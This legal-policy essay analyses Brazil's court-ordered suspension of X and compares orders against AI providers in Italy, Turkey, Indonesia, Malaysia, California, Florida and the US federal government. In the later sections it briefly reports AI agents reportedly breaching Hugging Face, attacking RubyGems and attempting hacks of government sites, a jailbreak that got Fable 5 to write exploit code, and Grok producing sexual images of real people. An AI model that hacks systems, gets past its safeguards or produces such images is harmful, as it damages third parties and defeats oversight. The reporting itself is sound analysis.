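Weber would have kept Article 12 but limited its suspension and prohibition penalties to companies that violate users' privacy. Judges could not have used them against a company for refusing an order that required it to deliberately weaken its own protections.

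Fachin went further and addressed the order to decrypt. In *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403*, the published text of his vote, Fachin (2023) asked whether the benefit to police justified the risk to everyone else's privacy. He borrowed the German legal theorist Robert Alexy's rule that the more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the more certain the court must be of the facts that justify it.

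Fachin did not find that certainty. Experts at the STF's public hearing had explained that any special access for the police creates a weakness that others can exploit. Criminals could also move to another app, so the police might benefit only briefly. Fachin concluded that the constitution does not allow judges to order access to end-to-end encrypted messages. He reasoned that judges therefore cannot punish a company for disobeying such an order.

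He then ruled out the penalty on separate grounds. In his view, only the national data protection authority, the ANPD, could suspend a service under Article 12, not the judges who authorise wiretaps. The ANPD could do so only for a serious violation of users' rights, and could take disobeyed court orders into account if the orders were legitimate.

Parts of Fachin's reasoning are open to challenge. He relied on an American report for the claim that encryption affects few investigations, but prosecutors at the hearing had said they needed intercepted messages in cases of child sexual abuse, organised crime, and drug and arms trafficking. He also admitted that the ANPD was not yet operating. If the STF had adopted his view in 2020, no official could have suspended a service under Article 12, however badly the company treated its users. This objection is much weaker now, because Veja's *Supremo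 Tribunal Federal volta a julgar regulação das redes sociais* (2026) reports that the ANPD enforces the Marco Civil.

Fachin wrote that companies offering encrypted services must still obey proportionate court orders for data they can supply without breaking encryption. WhatsApp told the STF that it already gave investigators metadata, such as access records, when a judge ordered it to.

After Fachin voted, Moraes asked for more time to study the cases, as any justice may, which paused the judgment. Neither case seems to have reached a final judgment by October 2026. In March 2022, the government used ADI 5527 to ask the STF to stop judges from blocking apps for disobeying orders. Weber rejected the request in April without ruling on the Telegram order, because the government had used the wrong procedure, according to Gazeta's *Rosa Weber, do STF, nega pedido do governo após caso de bloqueio*.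 In November 2024, the court listed Fachin's case with two cases on platforms' liability for their users' posts, as Gazeta's *STF inicia julgamento sobre atuação das redes sociais no Brasil* reported. The court decided the liability question in 2025 but apparently did not decide the one about blocking.

Weber retired in 2023, but her vote still counts under the STF's rules. Her successor, Flávio Dino, who voted to keep X blocked, therefore can't vote on the points she decided.

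### Whether the X order fits those votes

The encryption argument does not protect X, because X had to block nine accounts, whereas the company Fachin and Weber were dealing with would have had to weaken its product for every user. Fachin's rule about unlawful orders would help X only if the orders to block the accounts were unlawful, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

Both votes also limit Article 12 to violations of users' privacy, which is much harder to reconcile with the X order. Moraes blocked X because it had disobeyed him, not because it had mishandled users' data. Some of the nine accounts had exposed a police officer's family, but users did that, not the company. Fachin's reading would also have left the decision to the ANPD rather than a judge.

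Moraes and Zanin can answer that Article 12 applies "without prejudice" to other civil, criminal and administrative penalties, so it leaves the general power to enforce orders intact. The obvious reply is that the limits in Article 12 would then achieve little, because a judge could always avoid them by citing the Code of Civil Procedure. The 2020 votes by Weber and Fachin do not settle this, because both justices were interpreting the Marco Civil and theirs were only two of a possible eleven votes. Neither voted in the X case, because Weber had retired and Fachin was not on the First Panel.

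### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 26 June 2025 the STF changed the rules on when platforms must pay for harm caused by their users' posts. Since 2014, Article 19 of the Marco Civil had protected most platforms from liability unless they ignored a court order to remove a post. *From Shield to Scrutiny* (Massaro and Reis, 2025) explains that the court declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional. A platform is now liable for most unlawful posts if it fails to act after a notice. A court order is still required for defamation and similar offences, and for private messaging services.

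The court also confirmed that providers must keep a legal representative in Brazil who can answer to the authorities and carry out court orders. Judges who demand a representative now have much firmer legal support than the Civil Code gave Moraes.

The justices revised the ruling on 17 June 2026 and kept the representative duty, as Gazeta News' *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal* (2026) reported. Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, lists the main changes:

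- A platform that fails to act on a notice is liable together with the user who posted the material, where the law had previously made the platform pay only if the user did not.
- A platform does not have to pay if, after a careful review, it had reasonable doubt about whether the post was illegal.
- Platforms have 60 days to set up their systems for preventing the mass circulation of serious illegal content.

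It is less clear how small a service must be to be exempt from the representative duty. Massaro and Reis point out that the 2025 ruling covers nearly every online service, including blogs, forums and collaborative encyclopedias. Shortly before the revision, the justices were discussing whether to limit some of the new obligations to providers with more than a million registered users in Brazil, according to Jovem Pan's *STF forma maioria para obrigar big techs a cumprir obrigações* (2026). If the duty covers every service, thousands of foreign websites are probably breaking it, and a judge could act against almost any of them.

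Veja reported in September that the STF was again hearing appeals by the platforms, with Luiz Fux in charge, although Mondaq described the revised ruling as final. These were probably appeals in the other liability case, since Dias Toffoli had led the June proceedings. Fux proposed that the rules take effect only when the court publishes its final judgment. The other justices had until 14 September to vote.

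None of these accounts mentions blocking as the penalty for having no representative. The ruling mostly increases what a platform may have to pay, so judges have more options to try before blocking a service. But a company with no money in Brazil can ignore damages as easily as fines.

The ECA Digital, a law passed in September 2025 to protect children online, sets four penalties for companies: a warning, a fine, a temporary suspension of activities and a prohibition on them. Only courts can impose the last two. The law is a clearer legal basis for suspension than Article 12 because it does not tie suspension to data handling. However, these penalties apply only to breaches of the ECA Digital itself, so they would not have covered the orders against X.

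The ANPD enforces this law too, and Veja reports that it recently fined TikTok and ordered the suspension of live streams on Discord. Such an order removes one feature but leaves the rest of the service available. Internet providers cannot block a single feature, so the regulator needs the company's cooperation. It is unclear whether shutting down one feature counts as the kind of suspension that only a court can order.

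### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on blocking more often than most international courts. It asks whether a block has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. Three judgments show how much it requires of the legal basis.

*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) concerned a doctoral student who published his academic work on Google Sites, a free hosting service. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on another person's Google site, which prosecutors said insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said it could not block that site alone, so the court extended the order to all of Google Sites, including Yıldırım's pages.

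The European Court found that the block violated freedom of expression. Turkish law at the time let judges block a particular publication, but not an entire hosting service. The Turkish court had not considered a narrower measure or weighed the loss of so much lawful material, and there was no sign that anyone had told Google about the offending site. The European Court required blocking laws to strictly limit what an order can cover and to provide effective judicial review.

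In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three law academics challenged an order that blocked YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010 over about ten videos. Although the order did not name them or target anything they had posted, the court accepted them as victims because they used YouTube for their work and had no equivalent to replace it. It found a violation because the law did not allow a judge to block all of YouTube over some of its videos. A court may therefore block a whole service only if the law expressly allows it, and regular users must be able to challenge the block.

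Turkey's Article 8/A now expressly permits blocking a whole service, but the Wikipedia block showed that users gain little from a clearer law if officials apply it without good reasons.

*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) dealt with collateral blocking. Kharitonov ran a news site about electronic publishing. In 2012 his readers lost access because the site shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed stories that Russia's drug control agency wanted blocked. He had done nothing unlawful, and the Russian courts refused to consider whether the block was necessary or what it did to his site.

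The European Court found violations of his rights to freedom of expression and to an effective remedy. It criticised a system that let officials block an address without checking who else used it, notifying the owners of other sites or justifying the damage to them. Under this judgment, a blocking law has to protect people whose services only share equipment with the target, and let them complain to an independent court. In a related judgment the same day, *OOO Flavus v. Russia*, the court compared blocking an entire website to banning a newspaper or television station.

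None of these judgments concerned a company that had received a clear order and publicly refused to obey it. Defenders of the X order can point to this difference, especially in response to *Yıldırım*, where Google never had a chance to cooperate. But a court does not gain a power that parliament has not granted just because a company defies its order.

European judgments do not bind Brazil, but the country is a party to the American Convention on Human Rights. That convention imposes a similar test, according to Comas-Sanchez in *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Censorship*. He adds that the Inter-American Commission has joined a declaration calling blocks on entire platforms an extreme measure. The American convention also prohibits most prior censorship, which makes it stricter than the European convention on this point.

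### The test applied to X

**Legal basis.** Moraes can rely on a written power in the Code of Civil Procedure. Lawmakers made that power general because they could not foresee every way a party might avoid an order. X could hardly claim surprise, since Moraes had warned it explicitly. The STF's ruling on passports and driving licences also shows that judges may order measures that the law does not list.

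However, taking a debtor's passport burdens the debtor, while the X order burdened thousands of internet providers and millions of users who had not disobeyed any order. *Cengiz* requires a law that clearly allows a court to block a whole service, and a general power to coerce does not mention blocking. Article 12 mentions suspension but links it to data handling. The order's critics have the better argument at this step, though a ruling by the full STF in favour of the general power would at least make the law more predictable.

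**Aim.** Zanin said the block was meant to secure obedience to the STF's own decisions and protect the dignity of the courts. The orders behind the block also protected individuals. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that one user replied to the "Wanted" post about a police officer with the words "dead or alive?" A court must be able to enforce its orders in such cases to protect anybody on a foreign platform.

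Even so, critics can object that blocking entire accounts comes close to the prior censorship that the American Convention prohibits. Moraes's other aim, keeping extremist material off X before the elections, is even harder to defend because it could justify blocking almost any large social network during a campaign. The block had a legitimate aim to the extent that it enforced lawful orders against threats and harassment, and it would have been easier to defend if Moraes had relied on that aim alone.

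By 30 August the court had already tried the milder means of fines, a threat of arrest and asset freezes. Human Rights Watch says X did not obey the decisions or even appeal them for three weeks. An appeal would probably have failed, since the First Panel had just rejected a similar one. The case clearly met the substance of the judges' association's proposed condition that a warning and a fine must fail first.

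The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 1188* (2024) records Novo's argument that suspension was not the most suitable way to secure compliance. A stronger version of this objection is that the court blocked X before collecting any of the money it had frozen, and began collecting more than a week later. Moraes could have first collected the fines, or forbidden Brazilian companies to buy advertising on X, and waited to see how X responded.

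Waiting, however, would have left the threatening accounts online, and most of the money came from Starlink, whose liability was doubtful. An advertising ban would have been fairer to users, but X had just announced that it would not obey, so there was little reason to expect a quick result. The defenders have the better case, at least for the decision to block. The fine for VPN users is harder to defend, because it targeted people outside the dispute and the court did not first find out whether the block would work without it.

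Supporters of the suspension can argue, much as Dodge did about WhatsApp, that users lost one service for a limited time and could still publish elsewhere. Justice Cármen Lúcia stressed that the court had not banned any company or excluded anyone from a service that was operating legitimately, according to Gazeta's *STF mantém por unanimidade decisão de Moraes que suspende X no Brasil*.

Her point is legally correct, but it offers little help to a journalist whose sources and readers are all on X. Human Rights Watch found that the suspension harmed millions of users' rights to public participation, free expression and access to information. For example, they could not take part in global conversations on X about Brazil's forest fires. *Cengiz* also shows that a court should ask whether an alternative really replaces the blocked service. Zanin's vote does not discuss what users would lose.

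How serious these losses look depends on what the court weighs them against. Losses to 22 million people are very large if the block was about nine accounts, but they are easier to justify if it was about whether a large company must obey Brazilian courts. A judge can describe any disobedience in the second way, however, and a court that always does so will find nearly every block proportionate. A fairer approach is to consider the harm that the disobeyed order was meant to prevent, and then give extra weight to the company's open defiance. Under that approach, this is a close case on which reasonable judges could disagree.

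The order blocking X had no end date, but its conditions were clear, and X could meet them within days once it decided to. The court lifted the block the day after it confirmed payment. In the Wikipedia case, Turkey's Constitutional Court had called an indefinite block clearly disproportionate, but Wikipedia could end that block only by deleting articles that the court later found no adequate reason to suppress.

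Users had no control over any of these conditions, so for them the block was still indefinite. It also went on too long. From 27 September only unpaid fines kept it in place, and Brazilians spent another 11 days without X, including the first round of the municipal elections. Moraes had already shown that he could collect fines from frozen accounts, so a milder measure was clearly available. The block should have ended in late September, even though Moraes could reply that X had reappeared twice that month and that a company that leaves its fines unpaid has not really obeyed.

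Five justices reviewed the order within three days and published their reasons. Few blocked companies elsewhere have had a ruling from such senior judges so quickly. The justices also treated the result as provisional. A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024) quotes Fux as reserving the right to reconsider it when the court reached the merits.

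The reviewers were less independent than this suggests. Moraes was one of the five, and the police officer whom the accounts had targeted worked on his investigations. Moraes also chose to send the case to his own panel. A Gazeta notes that this reduced the risk of opposition from justices such as André Mendonça, who sat on the other panel and had disagreed with some of his decisions. Users and the bar association had no practical way to appeal the block. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Brazil’s Recent Decisions on X and VPN use*, from a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, argues that governments should always allow appeals against blocks that affect users' rights.

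Brazil could fix much of this without giving up the power to block. The full court could review any order that blocks an entire service. The justice who issued the order would not vote, and users' representatives could take part. In the X case, that might have taken a week or two longer, and the block could have stayed in force in the meantime.

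## Orders against AI providers and what the earlier cases show about them

None of the best-known orders against AI services is a court order blocking a whole service across a country. Regulators and ministries issued most of them. Of the two courts that have acted, the one in Ankara dealt with particular posts and the one in San Francisco with a single user.

| Service | Who gave the order | What it covered | Outcome |
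|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy (March 2023) | Data protection authority | Use of personal data from Italy | OpenAI withdrew, made changes and returned in four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy (January 2025) | Data protection authority | Use of personal data from Italy | DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it |
| Grok, Turkey (July 2025) | Ankara court | Certain posts | Chatbot stayed available |
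| Grok, Indonesia (January 2026) | Communications ministry | Whole chatbot | Lifted conditionally after 22 days |
| Grok, Malaysia (January 2026) | Communications regulator | Whole chatbot | Lifted after 12 days |
| ChatGPT, San Francisco (April 2026) | State court | One user's accounts | In force until a hearing on 6 May |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States (June 2026) | Commerce Department | Use by any foreign national | Lifted after 18 days |
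| OpenAI, Florida (September 2026) | Requested from a state court | New models and use by minors | No ruling reported |

### Italy's two data orders

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI must stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), its main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its model.

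The order bound only OpenAI and required nothing of internet providers. But a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user has typed, so in practice OpenAI could comply only by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy, which it did by geoblocking. It reopened the service on 28 April, after telling people more about how it used their data, letting them object to training on it, and adding an age check.

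The Garante issued a similar order in January 2025 against the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Such an order does not block access if the company ignores it. The Garante's success with OpenAI therefore depended on OpenAI wanting to stay in the European market, much as Brazil's pressure on Telegram depended on its Brazilian users.

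### What Italian programmers lost

Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, used Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT to measure the tool's effect on programmers. They collected records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in the other two countries, where ChatGPT was still available.

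Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure was whether a user published a *release*, a finished version of a program that others can download, on a given day. Among users in Italy who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the likelihood of a release fell by about 50 percent on the first two working days, Monday 3 and Tuesday 4 April. They found no significant difference over the next three working days in the study.

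The paper's summary describes this as a 50 percent fall in Italian developers' output, which overstates the result. On an average day only about 2.4 percent of these users published a release, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample included roughly 960 people with an organisation, so about a dozen fewer of them published a release on each of two days. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths. Three broader measures of coding activity did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no clear effect on any measure.

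This is also a 2023 result, from when ChatGPT was four months old. The same economists studied the ban again in 2024, using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, and found more mixed effects. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Neither result can show what a company would lose today if it had built its software around one provider's model.

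The evidence that people looked for a way around the ban is stronger. The economists used a weighted combination of other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. On 3 April searches were 52.2 points above that estimate, and over the working week they averaged 20.6 points above it. These are points on Google's scale, which sets the busiest day at 100, not percentages of all Italian searches.

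The study also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Use of its ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of *bridges*, unlisted entry points that are harder for a firewall to recognise, rose by about 9 percent. The authors suggest that people chose bridges to avoid being turned away from ChatGPT. That explanation doesn't fit a geoblock well, because OpenAI was checking the address at which traffic left Tor, and a bridge only disguises where traffic enters.

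Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost two days finding a workaround and then went back to normal. That is plausible, but the search data and the coding data cover different people, and some programmers may have managed without ChatGPT.

### Grok in Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia

In July 2025, prosecutors in Ankara went to court over Grok, the chatbot built into X by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced insults about President Erdoğan. The court blocked some of Grok's posts, reportedly about 50, but left the chatbot available.

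The Turkish order against Grok could target individual answers because Grok replies publicly on X, where each reply is a post with its own address that the platform can hide in Turkey. An answer in a private chat has no such address. Hiding a post also doesn't stop the chatbot from producing the same insult for the next person who asks. To prevent a kind of answer, a court has to make the company change the model or its filters, or else block the whole service.

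Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok by administrative action in January 2026, after users had made sexual images of real women and children with it. Indonesia's communications ministry acted on 10 January under a 2020 ministerial regulation, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. The ministry initially found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic content based on photos of Indonesian residents, Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported. The ministry also required X to explain the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*.

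Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, temporarily restricted access to Grok a day later. It had first tried a milder step, sending notices to X and xAI that month to demand stronger safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* lists repeated misuse involving women and minors among the grounds for the restriction. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur tried the chatbot that Sunday and got no response, according to a news report on LexisNexis, but this single test doesn't show whether the block worked across the country.

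Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. X had confirmed that the required security measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported that the regulator had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings but had not specified what these would involve. The block ended before any court was publicly involved.

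Indonesia kept its block longer. On 26 January its minister was still waiting for proof that Grok had met the government's requirements, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). X then sent a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry announced a conditional return on 1 February and said it would verify the measures and could block Grok again (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). The Philippines had also blocked Grok for a time, according to another news report on LexisNexis.

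X's owner had refused for weeks to block nine accounts in Brazil, but his companies settled with Indonesia and Malaysia within about three weeks. The demands differed in that sexual images of children are hard to defend in public, and X faced the same complaint in many countries at once, so it probably needed to change Grok whatever the two governments did. Their blocks may have brought the changes forward, but it is hard to say by how much. The companies' promises also resemble TikTok's in Pakistan, because officials can check a filter only by repeatedly trying to get past it.

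### One user in San Francisco

In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe asked a California court to cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. She alleged that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions and that he had used it to write fake psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. Police had arrested him in January on four felony counts, and a criminal court had found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility. The criminal court had then ordered his release because the state had delayed his transfer there.

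According to her filing, OpenAI's systems had once banned his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised to him. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, reported in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* that Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered his accounts to stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend them, so the order mainly prevented it from restoring them before the hearing.

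OpenAI could carry out this order in minutes, but an internet provider could not have done so at all, because it can't distinguish one person's ChatGPT account from another's. The order also did far less harm to other users than any block in this field, since only the former boyfriend lost access.

The blog's author still thought the order raised serious problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The user was not a party to the case, and the judge did not hear from him. OpenAI argued that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose was too broad, citing a Supreme Court ruling that struck down a law keeping people off social media. The blocking of whole accounts in Brazil drew a similar objection, although a risk of violence to a named person is about as strong a reason for an emergency order as a court will see. The order did not prevent the user from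 turning to another company's chatbot.

### Florida asks for much more

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The request is part of a lawsuit Florida filed in June against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

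According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing new models unless they have independent safety guardrails. The state also wants the company to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. Other demands concern the chatbot's human-like manner and its tendency to prolong conversations.

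To support the demand about new models, the motion cites incidents involving OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task without waiting for instructions at each step. The incidents include a breach of the AI model hosting site Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempted hacks of US government websites. The motion also points out that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for a slower pace and, in its words, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

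Florida's demands about children fit its lawsuit better than its demand about new models. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive and harmful business practices, and a state can regulate how companies treat its consumers. The hacking incidents mostly harmed organisations outside Florida, and a judge might reasonably ask why a county court should decide how a California company trains its models. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, adds that federal law could override some state rules. If Florida won, OpenAI could change ChatGPT in the state or block some services there by location, but blocking by location would not satisfy an order about developing models.

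There is no sign of a ruling so far. The October Hindustan Times article *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions the request but no decision. OpenAI told reporters it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The US government issued the most drastic order so far against an AI provider, and did so without a court. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

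The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department used its power over exports, which can include letting a foreigner in California use controlled technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular AI model.

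Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 for all users, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns.

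Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tested reproduced the exploit code. If that is right, the order protected very little. But this account comes from a company that wanted its product restored, and the government has not published comparable detail.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted 18 days after the suspension.

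Around the same time, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes this as a government decision to restrict access, so the request differed little from an order.

Anthropic objected publicly while it complied. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Its customers could not read the letter containing the order, and no vote was held on it. The X order had serious faults, but Moraes published his reasons and four other justices voted on them within three days.

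### The X order applied to an AI provider

Suppose Brazil's STF issued the same order against a foreign AI company as it did against X. Brazilians use the company's chatbot through a website and a phone app. Developers send requests to its model from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). Cloud companies resell the model from their own data centres, and other firms build it into products such as a bank's customer service chat.

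| Who receives the order | What it would stop | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider | All direct use in Brazil, if it obeys | Everything, if it refuses |
| Anatel and internet providers | Website, app, and API requests sent over their networks | Cloud resale, and products that contact the model from abroad |
| Apple and Google | New installations and updates of the app | Website, API, cloud resale and other firms' products |
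| Operators of the main data lines | Some traffic that smaller providers fail to block | Cloud resale and requests from abroad |
| People who use VPNs | Evasion by those who fear the fine | Evasion by everyone else |
| Payment companies and banks | Some subscriptions, and access to frozen money | Free use, and payments made through a cloud company |

The AI provider could do far more than anyone else on this list. It knows which accounts pay with Brazilian cards and which API customers gave a Brazilian address. It would not face the problem Anthropic had in June, because a user's country is much easier to check than a user's nationality. But Moraes turned to internet providers because X had refused to comply, so the rest of the comparison assumes that the AI provider refuses too.

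The website and app would be the easy part to block. Internet providers would block the company's domain names, and most people would lose the chatbot about as quickly as they lost X. If the company moved its traffic to a content delivery network, Anatel would again need that network's help.

The API is harder to block. It usually has its own domain name, which the court would have to list separately. Even then, a request fails only if it crosses a network that applies the block. A start-up in Recife may run its software on a rented server in Virginia, whose requests to the model don't pass through a Brazilian provider, so its Brazilian customers would see no change. A competitor that used the model for the same purpose but kept its servers in its own office in Brazil would lose access at once.

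Requests for a resold model go to the cloud company's address, which also serves other firms' models and many unrelated businesses. Blocking that address would repeat Russia's mistake with Telegram. A court would instead have to order the cloud company to switch the model off for Brazilian customers, and the X order included no equivalent step. Dealing with the cloud company may be easier than dealing with the AI provider, because the big cloud companies have offices, staff and income in Brazil, so a judge can fine them and expect to be paid.

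The return of Fable 5 suggests that access through a provider's own platforms and access through other companies need separate attention. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, customers regained the model first on Anthropic's own platforms, while Anthropic said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as it could.

Other firms' products that use a blocked model are the hardest to find. A customer who types a question into a bank's chat contacts only the bank, whose server passes the question to the model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for every tool that could call the suspended models, including hidden aliases and fallback rules, and to check whether a supplier was still routing requests to them. Many firms evidently did not know whether they were still using the models. An order telling all of them to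 stop would cover thousands of companies that had not disobeyed any order, and could interrupt services unrelated to the dispute.

The VPN fine would be difficult to apply to an order against an AI provider. Cármen Lúcia understood the fine in the X case as a penalty for deliberately getting around the court. A firm whose server was in Virginia before the order uses the blocked model every day without having tried to get around the court.

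Financial pressure might work better on an AI provider that depends on subscriptions than it did on X. Blocking card payments would cut off its revenue from paying Brazilian users, including those who reach it through a VPN. Freezing a related company's accounts, as Moraes did with Starlink, is more doubtful. He relied on Musk's control of both X and Starlink, and a cloud company that owns a minority share of an AI provider does not control it.

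### Whether the pressure would work

The earlier cases suggest that an AI provider would often comply if the demand were easy and the market mattered to it. OpenAI in Italy and X in Indonesia fit that pattern, while DeepSeek resembles LinkedIn in Russia or Rumble in Brazil. A demand that no model ever give a certain kind of answer would more closely resemble WhatsApp's case. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make its safeguards perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so if a court refused to lift a block until a provider did so, the block would be permanent.

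AI users also depend less on any one company than social network users do. People on WhatsApp or X need the others who are there, but someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can switch to a rival the same day. This makes a long block easier for a court to sustain, because there should be less of the outcry that ended the WhatsApp and Telegram orders within days. It also means the provider may lose customers permanently.

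Easy switching also weakens a block meant to stop a harm. If a criminal can get the same help from another model, blocking one provider mainly inconveniences its honest users. A block makes most sense when the blocked service can do something dangerous that its rivals cannot. In June, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether this condition was met.

The comparison is less reassuring for companies that have built on an API, which would be in a similar position to the Brazilians who earned their living on X. These companies may need weeks to test a replacement, and Greenberg Traurig warns that switching can raise problems with data handling rules and promises to customers.

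### What a national block leaves running

A block in Brazil would not stop the provider from training its next model, because training takes place in data centres that Brazilian users never contact. The company's staff could also keep using its most capable models, including unreleased ones. This limit mattered little in the X case, because the harm came from posts that people in Brazil could read. With AI, some of the feared harms come from the company's own work. OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and blocking ChatGPT in Brazil would not have affected them.

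A block creates a particular problem when AI agents are already running. An agent that runs on a laptop in São Paulo and sends each step to the provider's API would fail at its next request. An agent that runs on the provider's servers would continue after its user lost access, and that user may be the person best placed to stop it. A court could avoid this by giving users a few hours to shut down their agents or, if the provider were willing to obey, by ordering it to halt them.

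Blocking an online service does not stop people from running models they have already downloaded. Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish the files that make up a model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the company again. Italy's order against DeepSeek therefore could not affect copies already on Italian computers. A court could forbid sites to host the files, but removing existing copies would require searching people's computers.

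An authority in an AI company's home country can act on the company directly, without using internet providers. The Commerce Department sent one letter, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn two models from customers worldwide. The order also restricted the company's foreign employees, which a block by internet providers cannot do. A home court can similarly summon executives and fine a company whose money and staff are within its power. It can also order the company itself to act, as Judge Kahn did.

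Such an order could in principle cover training, as Florida wants. Compliance would be much harder to check than compliance with a block. Volunteers with OONI's app can tell whether a website loads, but nobody outside the company can see whether it has started to train a new model. A judge would need inspectors in the data centres, or at least sworn reports and someone able to verify them.

A foreign court can't easily use this power. If the STF wanted an American AI company to stop training, it would have to ask the US authorities for help, the route Rumble's chief executive insisted on, and they could refuse. Brazilian users also depend on US decisions for access to American models. A customer in São Paulo lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington, and no Brazilian judge could have ordered the US government to restore it.
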